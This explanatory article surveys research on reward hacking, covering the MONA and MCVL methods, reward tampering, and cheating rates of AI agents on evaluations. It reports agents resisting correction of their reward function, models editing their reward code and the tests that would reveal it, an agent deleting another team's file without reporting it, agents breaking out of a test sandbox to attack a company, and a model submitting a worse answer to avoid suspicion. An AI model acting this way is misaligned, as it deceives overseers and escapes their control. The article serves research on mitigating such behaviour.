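Some rats seem to have pursued a reward they had never received. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (Byrnes, 2020) describes the experiment, by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan. The rats had never lacked salt. Whenever a small lever appeared in their cage, a device sprayed extremely salty water into their mouths, and they quickly learned to dislike the lever. The researchers then injected the rats with chemicals that made them feel severely deprived of salt. The next time the lever appeared, without any spray, the rats went straight to it and gnawed at it.

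*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that laboratory animals almost never run short of salt. Salt therefore suits such an experiment, because researchers can create a need the animal has never had.

Byrnes argued that an agent that learns about reward only from past rewards could not behave like this, because the salty water had always been unpleasant. In an online discussion, another researcher objected that most model-based methods can evaluate the reward function in any imagined state. Such a planner would predict that the lever brings salt, calculate that salt is now rewarding, and approach it.

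Byrnes replied that the answer depends on the planner. AlphaZero can apply the true rule for winning to any position it imagines, whereas MuZero has to use the rewards it has received to learn to predict others. He doubted that a brain could run its true reward function on imagined cases, because that function depends on hormones, millions of pain receptors and much else. The other researcher agreed that a planner without access to the reward function would fail.

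In 2024 Byrnes replaced his account with *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, saying that the old one contained many mistakes. He now proposes that the rats learned to expect salt when the lever appeared, and that an innate circuit treats this expectation as good or bad depending on what the body needs. On this account, evolution had supplied the reward for salt before any rat needed it. Sobal and colleagues similarly gave their planner a reversed goal without training it further.

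The newer article also describes rats that failed a comparable test. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later tested thirsty but not hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more often. The rats apparently had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

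Byrnes suggests that the difference may be due to how soon the outcome follows. The salty spray came as soon as the lever disappeared, after eight seconds. To get sugar water, a rat had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In an early version of the experiment, a change in hunger directly affected flap opening but not lever pressing. If innate rewards affect only the last step or so before an outcome, they would not by themselves lead an animal through a sequence as long as the eight moves to the robot's switch.

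Other findings fit this explanation less well. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that salt-depleted rats also work harder for salt, even if they have never been depleted before. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another. Later, with nothing to drink in either compartment, salt-deprived rats preferred the one where they had drunk salt solution, and the others preferred the one where they had drunk water. Reversing which rats were deprived reversed their preferences.

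These results don't prove that the rats were planning. The salt spray had always come regardless of what the rats did, so gnawing the lever did nothing to produce it. An animal could also, without planning, store how much salt to expect from each place or event and multiply that by the current value of salt, as the simulated agents of Menezes and colleagues did with food in their maze. The results are better evidence that an agent can seek an outcome that has never rewarded it if something in the agent can already score that outcome correctly.

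### Scoring plans by the present reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a planner has a reason to tamper. They distinguish the reward function the designers intend from the one the agent currently has, which can change over time through the agent's actions or the designers' corrections. Let Θₜ be the settings of the agent's reward function at time t, and Sₜ the state of the world. A standard agent chooses its actions at time k to maximise

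R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

Each future state gets its score from whatever reward function is in force by then, so the agent can gain by changing the settings. The proposed alternative, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, keeps the present settings throughout:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

The paper illustrates the difference with a small grid world in which the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Passing the square where the user stands corrects the function. The agent can also change the reward for rocks or diamonds by stepping on two other squares.

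| Agent | Best course of action by its own scoring |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both |
| Uses the present function and expects its later choices to follow any new one | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the present function and plans as if it will never change | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent in the middle row doesn't tamper to get more reward, but it resists correction because it predicts that it would then collect diamonds, which its current reward function penalises. The agent in the last row has no such reason to resist, because it ignores how a correction would affect its later behaviour. It first plans to collect rocks, then changes its plan when its reward function changes.

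The same difference appears with the parcel robot. A robot that takes its later choices into account predicts that after pressing the switch it would get 10 at every step and have no reason to deliver anything. If it then stopped working, its present reward function would score that future at 0, so it avoids the switch. It would also resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its reward. A robot that ignores future changes still scores pressing the switch at only 85 and has no reason to resist a correction.

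Everitt and colleagues prove these results by assuming that the reward function scores only states of the world and that its settings do not affect the world directly. If other agents can read the settings, for example, an agent might change them to persuade the others that it will cooperate. For the agent that considers its later choices, they also assume that the settings carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change them just to learn something from the user's reaction.

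The table shows how agents with these objectives would behave if they acted optimally, which a trained agent may not do. The distinction also applies to model-free methods. The paper cites earlier analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to the reward function, while some versions of SARSA may take them into account.

An agent could also treat the intended reward function as unknown and learn about it from the user. In the grid world, such an agent would go to the user as soon as possible. It would have no reason to distort what it learns, but it might want the information badly enough to get it in unacceptable ways, such as interrogating the user by force.

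### Checking an experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of keeping to present values into a training method, MCVL. They added it to model-free agents, which learn about a reward by receiving it. The agent also has a reward model, a network that predicts the reward for each action. It handles each new step as follows:

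1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the agent stores the step in its memory as usual.
2. If not, it makes two copies of its networks. It trains one on its existing memory and the other on the same memory plus the new step.
3. It tries out both resulting policies from the same starting states, usually in a simulator, and scores them with its present reward model and critic.
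4. It stores the new step only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the step and restarts the episode.

When the parcel robot first presses the switch, it gets a reward of 10 where it expected none. The copy that learns from this experience heads for the switch instead of delivering parcels. The robot's current reward model scores that copy lower, so the robot discards the experience.

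If the agent's estimate of a policy's return is never off by more than ε, the agent is guaranteed to reject any step that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate one copy and underrate the other. In practice ε is unknown, and it can be large if the reward model is wrong.

The researchers tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs on each. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target that moved between episodes. It also got a bonus of 50 if its tip stayed in a small, fixed region for 15 steps in a row. Random movement would almost never earn this bonus, but the ordinary model-free agent consistently discovered it because the target sometimes appeared inside the region, which led the arm there. An estimate based on random exploration, such as 65,536 attempts for the parcel robot, can therefore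 be far too high.

MCVL filtered out these steps. On all seven tasks, it performed about as well as an agent trained directly on the intended reward, while the ordinary agents learned to hack. On the simulated robots, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary agent.

Opryshko and colleagues also achieved much of this with a simpler method. They trained the reward model on early experience that contained no hacking, froze it, and had the agent learn from the model's predictions instead of from new rewards. This agent matched the one trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks.

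Freezing the reward model failed in a grid world where the shortest path crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Nine of the ten runs with the frozen model performed worse than the worst run trained on the intended reward, whereas MCVL did well. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model, so its predicted return rose far above what was achievable while its actual performance collapsed. Keeping the current reward function therefore protects an agent only to the extent that the function is accurate in situations the agent has not yet encountered.

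MCVL also needs early experience without hacking. In a grid world about moving a box, it hacked as much as the ordinary agent without prior training, but 300 steps of training in a safe version of the task prevented this in every run. The method cannot remove a flaw that the reward model has already learned to score highly. The researchers give the example of a boat-racing agent that repeatedly collects boosts instead of following the course.

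In another task, an agent had to water tomatoes, but stepping on a bucket corrupted the reward function's inputs by making every square look like a watered tomato. MCVL prevented hacking only when the researchers gave it a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes, so that the predicted results of stepping on the bucket no longer looked good. A planner that scores predicted camera images would need the same correction.

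MCVL checks a step only after the agent has taken it, so the parcel robot has already pressed the switch once by the time MCVL rejects the experience. A planner that may press the switch on its first attempt needs a check on the plan before it acts, and that check cannot rely on the predicted reward that made the plan attractive.

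## Training without long-range foresight: the MONA experiments

The parcel robot learns to head for the switch only if its first move gets credit for the reward that follows its eighth. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent's learning is short-sighted because it uses only the reward for the present step. An overseer, either a person or another program, supplies the foresight by judging how useful the step will be later.

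### Two training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return, r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, and so credits an action with everything that follows it. MONA replaces all the later rewards with a single number:

r₀ + A

Here A is the approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

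Suppose the parcel robot's overseer expects it to spend its time on deliveries. Another step of work earns 1 now, and the overseer forecasts 0.99 × 100 = 99 for later steps, so work scores 100. A step towards the switch earns nothing now. The overseer assumes that the robot will then turn back, and forecasts 0.99² × 100 = 98. Training therefore favours work. Under ordinary training, once the robot had learned the route, the step towards the switch would score 923 and work would score 100. The overseer does not need to know what the switch does, or even notice that the robot is heading for it.

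Short-sighted training without approval would be the same as setting γ to 0, so the agent in the five rooms would have no reason to leave room A.

Farquhar and his co-authors also worked out which later events each kind of agent has a reason to influence. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action affects that thing and that thing affects what the agent maximises. Under ordinary training, this covers every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, it covers only the state the action leads to directly, the immediate reward and the approval. An agent that scores plans by its present reward function may still gain by sending that function false reports later, but a MONA agent gets no credit for reports it could send only after further steps. The MONA agent still has a reason to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is.

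### Hacks that take several steps

Because that incentive remains, the method addresses only some reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes an unwanted action that earns a high reward by itself. Examples are the football agent's touches of the ball and a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high return from an unwanted strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, the parcel robot earns nothing by walking to the switch unless it also presses it.

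MONA does not address single-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can detect and prevent it more easily than multi-step hacking, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead them in one step. Over many steps, an agent can interfere with the checks on its later actions or reach situations that people do not understand.

This argument depends on the size of a step, which could be a single message or an hour of work. If a step is long enough, the agent can carry out a whole hidden plan within it. The researchers therefore advise designers to choose the largest step they can evaluate accurately, but to keep it well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm.

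### A model that writes its own tests

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output, then wrote a program to pass them. This setup represents a situation in which developers cannot fully check a model's work and rely on the model for part of the evaluation.

A separate copy of Gemini, which did not learn during the experiment, graded whether each test was valid and correct. It was not instructed to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training also credited the program's reward to the tests written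 before it.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking strongly. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. A program that sorted the list would also have passed, but the one that returned it unchanged was eight characters shorter and so received 0.016 more reward. Later in training, the agent settled on programs that always returned the same value.

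The MONA agent wrote varied tests and a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on tests the researchers had held back. Both agents tried the multi-step hack during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because its agent never found the hack.

An early sign of the difference appeared after 300 to 400 steps, before the training curves clearly showed any hacking. Both agents wrote mostly sensible programs, but for a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

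In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Daniel Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why the method worked here. Filan pointed out that ten copies of one correct test should get full marks for correctness, so MONA seems to give the agent no reason to write better tests. Lindner replied that the grader probably favoured thorough tests somewhat, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He also thought the model had no initial tendency to write trivial tests. The team did not try a grader that considered correctness alone.

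The comparison between the two methods is still fair because they shared a grader. But MONA only removed the incentive to write trivial tests, so something else had to favour good ones. It also did not prevent a single-step hack in which the agent, in the second step, wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers used the penalty for long code to discourage this.

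Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this subtly affected its learning.

Another two-step task involved loan applications. Ordinary training produced a model that relied on applicants' nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

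### Blocking the camera

The team needed an environment with more than two steps to show how the danger grows with an agent's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up rewards. They used a four-by-four grid world based on an idea that Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published in 2015. The grid contains two boxes and has a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in.

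The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. It can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5, less than the reward for the second box. The hack therefore always increases the total reward if the agent has time to finish it.

The researchers solved this task by value iteration with an exact model of the grid, so the agent could find the hack without any trials. They made the overseer's forecasts by calculating how much reward a policy that pushes in just one box would go on to earn from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't bring that policy any closer to pushing in its box, so the forecasts give the agent no reason to do it.

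The MONA experiments then varied the agent's planning horizon from 1 step to 50. The agent planned for itself up to that horizon and relied on the forecasts for what came after. With a horizon of one step, it pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this hack needed fewer steps, and with a long enough horizon it always did so.

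This is a direct test of whether foresight makes unintended behaviour more likely. With the task, rewards and model of the grid unchanged, the agent started hacking once it could plan far enough ahead for the second box to make blocking the camera worthwhile. The parcel robot crossed a similar threshold when its planner looked ten steps ahead instead of nine. In other versions of the grid, where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons remained safe. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps its hacks require, so they could not use such a curve to choose a safe horizon.

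The team also trained neural networks on the grid by trial and error, using Proximal Policy Optimization, the method that produced the hide-and-seek agents. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the team's released data. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, there was no hacking, and the intended behaviour occurred in 99.9% of cases. Heath also reran the value-iteration version, but the neural-network percentages come from the original training runs, so they are not an independent replication.

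MONA's change to credit assignment can remove a hack that an agent already knows, as well as keep an agent from discovering one. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a network that always hacked. MONA replaced the hacking with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to train a new network.

### Noisy forecasts

The overseer in the grid world was unrealistically good, because its forecasts came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. The researchers therefore added random errors to the forecasts. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, since it had to make up for the overseer's mistakes with its own planning, but the horizon at which hacking began changed little.

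So noise narrows the range of horizons at which the agent is both competent and safe. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked with noisy forecasts, and that noise did less damage than he had expected. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

Lindner acknowledges that random errors are a mild test. They are unlikely to favour every step of a particular hack, whereas a person may make the same mistake each time.

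Heath tried an overseer that had to learn its judgements. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another did the same for the hack, and the difference served as approval. The best of these agents never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That figure comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that fails at most of its attempts has little opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer would be safe after full training.

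### Approval that depends on outcomes

Improving a grader's forecast by observing what happens next can restore the agent's incentive to hack. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the grader's judgement of the first step with the result when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The training was still short-sighted, but the agent's decisions again depended on nationality, because its first step now earned more if it led the fixed model to a decision with a high reward.

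The researchers describe a range of ways to produce approval, listed here from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at its approval | What training can reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Steps in plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Steps whose value the overseer can see |
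| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a market where traders bet on the result | Also hacks whose success the predictor foresees without reporting that they are unwanted |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the reward | Also steps that nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real environment | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

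The MONA paper says the second method will probably be the right choice in many cases, and uses it in the main experiments. The fifth method amounts to planning with a world model and scoring the plan by its predicted reward. An overseer who uses an accurate world model this way restores the foresight that MONA removes from the agent.

An overseer can make a similar mistake without any simulator. Filan recounts an objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020, in which an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, predicts that it will sell well and approves the paragraph, without realising that the book will be propaganda. Training then rewards the first step of a harmful plan, even though the reward covers only that paragraph.

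Filan concludes that an intermediate level of understanding is the most dangerous, where overseers correctly predict that an action will have a good result but miss the harmful way in which the agent will reach it. For example, an agent might propose setting up a company, and the overseer might predict its profits but not the fraud behind them. Overseers who did not foresee the good result would have no reason to approve the action, and those who saw exactly how the agent would achieve it could reject the method.

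Lindner accepts that this could happen, particularly with prediction markets. He expects it to be less common than the other two cases, because he struggles to think of situations where someone predicts the outcome well but misjudges the path to it. The experiments do not settle this disagreement. In the grid world, the policy behind the forecasts never pushed in a second box, so the forecasts could not reward blocking the camera for making a second box possible.

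### What the training cannot guarantee

Even a careful overseer would not make MONA a proof of safety. A short horizon usually limits how much reward an agent can collect, but there are exceptions. Suppose an agent chooses between two paths that each give three rewards, without discounting:

| Horizon | Path with rewards 1, −10, 100 | Path with rewards −1, 10, −100 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
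| 1 step | 1 | −1 | The path worth 91 in total |
| 2 steps | −9 | 9 | The path worth −91 in total |
| 3 steps | 91 | −91 | The path worth 91 in total |

The agent that looks one step ahead makes the best choice by luck. An agent could stumble into a multi-step reward hack in the same way, if the early steps happen to look good in the short term. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, but they could not find assumptions that would let them rule it out.

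Short-sighted training also doesn't always produce a short-sighted agent. Language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. A network may also acquire aims that its training never specifically rewarded, as the Sokoban agent did when it came to choose between routes based on which one connected first. MONA removes a reason for training to produce multi-step hacks, but it may not stop a model whose existing aims lead it to plan one.

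### The price in good strategies

The same restriction applies to good plans. In the five rooms, an overseer who knows about the goal can forecast 0.656 for the first move, so the agent can learn to leave room A on its first trial there. One-step Q-learning needed 21 trials. But if the overseer believes the corridor is a dead end, the overseer forecasts 0 for every move before the last. However many times the agent reaches the goal by chance, it will learn only to go on from room E.

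A MONA agent can do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the return an expert would earn by taking over after the agent's action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. At each step, it finds the action that would leave the expert in the best position, even if the expert would have chosen a different one. If the expert's policy is the best possible, so is the agent's. Both results concern the measured reward, so they do not show that the agent does what its designers want.

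Lindner thinks such agents could become much better than people at some tasks, because judging an idea is often easier than having it. He gives the example of recognising a student's research proposal as excellent without being able to come up with it himself.

MONA's designers expect that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because its value surprised human experts. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. He notes that Lee Sedol thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it, and that commentators seemed to understand it once they had seen it. He thinks some new opening moves that computers have found are better examples, since people may need to look about ten moves ahead to see why they work.

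Filan proposed an experiment to measure how much strength a program loses when it is trained without long-range foresight. Someone could train a Go program with short-sighted credit, using a strong amateur's estimates of each position as approval, and see how far the program surpassed the amateur. Go suits this test because its rules define winning exactly, so any loss of strength would come from the limits on foresight rather than a faulty reward.

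Following the reward less closely can be an advantage when the reward is faulty, as in the coding task. But all of the published tasks were designed with a faulty reward, so they cannot show how much MONA would reduce performance in ordinary use. The team also built an auction game in which it expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. Lindner says the main gap in the work is the lack of realistic tests. When the project began, he says, training language models over many steps was too difficult for the more complex tasks the team had planned.

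Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring, rather than MONA, as the first step for the systems of early 2025. They judged that those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. They see a use for MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers cannot trust a monitor to catch them all.

Lindner points out that much chatbot training already resembles MONA, because people rate single responses and the model learns from each rating separately. The choice of training method matters more when a model works on its own for a long time. Developers could let it work for a day and reward the final result, or stop it after an hour and reward a sensible approach.

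## Language-model agents and shortcuts they were never trained on

A language-model agent is the neural network behind a chatbot, connected to tools such as a code editor, a command line or a web browser. It writes a command, reads the result and writes the next one, sometimes for hours. Some of these agents have taken shortcuts on tasks they had never practised. Whether they found those shortcuts by planning ahead depends partly on what they learned in training.

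### Text first, rewards later

Training begins with pretraining. The network reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each token, the training process reduces

loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is 0.69 if the network gave the actual next token a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gave it 5%. This stage involves no reward and no goal. But the text includes repair manuals, chess games and records of programmers' commands with the computer's replies, and predicting it well requires knowing how repairs, chess moves and commands turn out.

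Reinforcement learning comes later, usually after some training on worked examples. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that large runs now use about a million training environments and that this stage on balance takes more computing than pretraining. One model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks.

A common method for this stage is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts the same task several times, and the training process compares each reward with the others:

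advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and two pass the tests and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If one of the two passing attempts used a shortcut and the other solved the task as intended, training reinforces both equally.

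### Model-free or model-based?

These agents can be called model-free because this update does not predict the consequences of an action. The designers do not supply a transition function or a search procedure either, and the agent acts by sampling tokens from its policy. GRPO belongs to the same family as the method that trained the hide-and-seek agents, and Turner's argument about reward was about that family.

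Gwern Branwen strongly disagrees with the label, arguing that ordinary pretraining makes language models model-based before any reinforcement learning. He also argues that a very capable system without planning would be implausibly wasteful, because it would have to learn a separate habit for every kind of person or program it dealt with, while a system that had learned how agents behave in general could immediately plan around a new kind.

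The pretraining formula gives his view some support. From records of commands and replies, a single network learns two things:

p(next command | record so far)

p(reply | record so far and command)

The first is a policy, imitated from whoever typed the commands. The second has the form of the transition function T(s, a, s′), with text in place of states. An agent can use the second to plan, by writing out what each of several commands would probably do before choosing one, or it can simply type whatever usually comes next. As with the Sokoban agent, the training method does not determine which of these the trained network does.

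Steven Byrnes points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that pretraining turns a language model's predictions into behaviour. A model-based agent can learn where queuing leads by watching a man queue for ice cream, without wanting to join him, just as the parcel robot could know what the switch does and leave it alone. But a network that learns to predict what people write in some situation will write the same thing there itself, even if it has never been rewarded for doing so.

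Pretraining supplies ready-made strategies as well as knowledge. Byrnes thinks language models get most of their abilities from pretraining. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies already in the pretraining data. Selecting a strategy sometimes contributed more to performance than improving one.

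A shortcut that no reward taught directly could thus have several origins, and each should respond to a different change:

| Origin | What the agent does | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Repeats a trick that people have described | Removing the descriptions from the training text |
| Generalised habit | Transfers a kind of trick that earned reward on other tasks | Removing the reward for it on those tasks |
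| Foresight | Predicts that the trick will pay off here | Changing what the agent expects it to earn |

A shortcut can have more than one of these origins. An agent might know a trick from text, have a habit of looking for tricks, and also check whether this one would work.

### From flattery to reward tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) was an early test of whether a language model's habit of taking shortcuts generalises to new tasks. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly bad behaviour, from agreeing with users' political views to altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then gave the model a new task in which it could edit a copy of the program that computed its reward, something no earlier task had rewarded.

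The model changed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts. In seven of those, it also altered the tests that could have revealed the change. A version not trained on the earlier tasks never changed its reward in 100,000 attempts.

Copying alone can't explain this difference, because both versions had the same pretraining. The earlier rewards must have made tampering more likely, even though they were for other behavior. Foresight may have helped too, since a model needs some idea of what a reward program does before it can edit the right part. But a planner like the parcel robot's, which picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, would have tampered in nearly every attempt once it understood the program. Retraining the model to behave well on the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

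### Cheating on unfamiliar tasks

By 2026, researchers were finding shortcuts at much higher rates. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the institute's cybersecurity tests, in which an agent must find a hidden string of text in a simulated computer system. All five models tested tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs.

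In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested whether instructions could prevent cheating. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but they cheated in 37.1% of those passes, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Many had looked up published solutions.

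The next version of the instructions required the models to solve each task legitimately and not to search for the answer. The strictest version also listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more after a warning than before it. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

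Looking up a published solution takes little foresight. Programmers do it all the time, and it is sensible on most real tasks. NIST, the US standards institute, calls the use of information that a test's designers did not mean to provide "solution contamination", a term that covers both innocent searches and deliberate theft. The effect of the warnings is harder to interpret, because a model that weighs payoffs and one that simply follows instructions should both cheat less when cheating means failure. The shift to other methods suggests that some models were still trying to get the answer by any remaining means.

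Cheating rates also differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers do not train on them.

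| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the models near the top means little, but the gap between top and bottom is too large to be chance. Copying from public text is unlikely to explain much of that gap, because developers use much the same text. The later stages of training probably matter more. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, so a better ability to foresee consequences, if the newer model has one, did not lead to more cheating.

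The test counts quite different acts as cheating. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Deleting the file was the most direct way to do what it had been asked, and the agent did not have to predict how someone would score its work.

### Signs of habit and signs of foresight

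One experiment suggests that different reward hacks have something in common inside the network. Developers can penalise the hacks that an automatic monitor catches during training, but this may teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead let the model learn from the hacks they caught, but only in a separate set of network weights, which they deleted after training. This could prevent both the hacks the monitor had caught and hacks it had been unable to detect. If the hacks had been unrelated, deleting what the model learned from the detected ones should have left the others intact. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

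Models that learn to cheat during training can also go on to misbehave in more serious ways. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026 as evidence.

Other incidents are hard to explain without some foresight. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Most steps in such a plan bring no reward, like the parcel robot's steps toward the switch, so the agents are unlikely to have found it by chance. But they did not have to foresee the whole plan, because they could try something, read the result and try something else within one task.

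*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two further cases. During an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. These submissions helped only because the model could use the information later, much as the trivial tests in MONA's coding task helped only once the program had to pass them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, writing that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If that sentence reflects how the model made its choice, it used foresight, because it chose its action based on a reaction it predicted.

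Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, though, because a model can act for reasons it does not write down, and the reasons it does write down may not determine what it does. Researchers have also looked inside the network, as others did with the Sokoban agent. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers used simple probes to detect from the network's internal numbers whether a training environment was easy to exploit. When they suppressed the network's representation of the grader (the program that scores its work), the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

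### False facts about a grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to test directly whether a model acts on what it expects a grader to reward, which they call reward-seeking. This is difficult to observe when users want the same behaviour that the grader rewards, because a model following either one would act the same way. The researchers therefore needed situations where the users' wishes and the grader's rewards conflict. Telling the model about such a conflict would not be enough, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test or disbelieve it.

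They changed what the model had learned instead:

1. They wrote descriptions of two imaginary worlds. In one, the grader rewards code with single quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They had a language model expand each preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what each party preferred but did not show any AI system acting on it.
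3. They trained one copy of the model on the documents from the first world and another copy on those from the second.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, which did not mention the preferences, and counted how often each style appeared.

The result is a single number:

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it − rate when the grader wants the opposite

If 70% of the programs use single quotation marks in the first world and 40% in the second, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The opposing party is essential because, in early trials without one, models that had learned what one party preferred inferred that the others wanted the same. The researchers therefore could not tell whom a model was trying to please.

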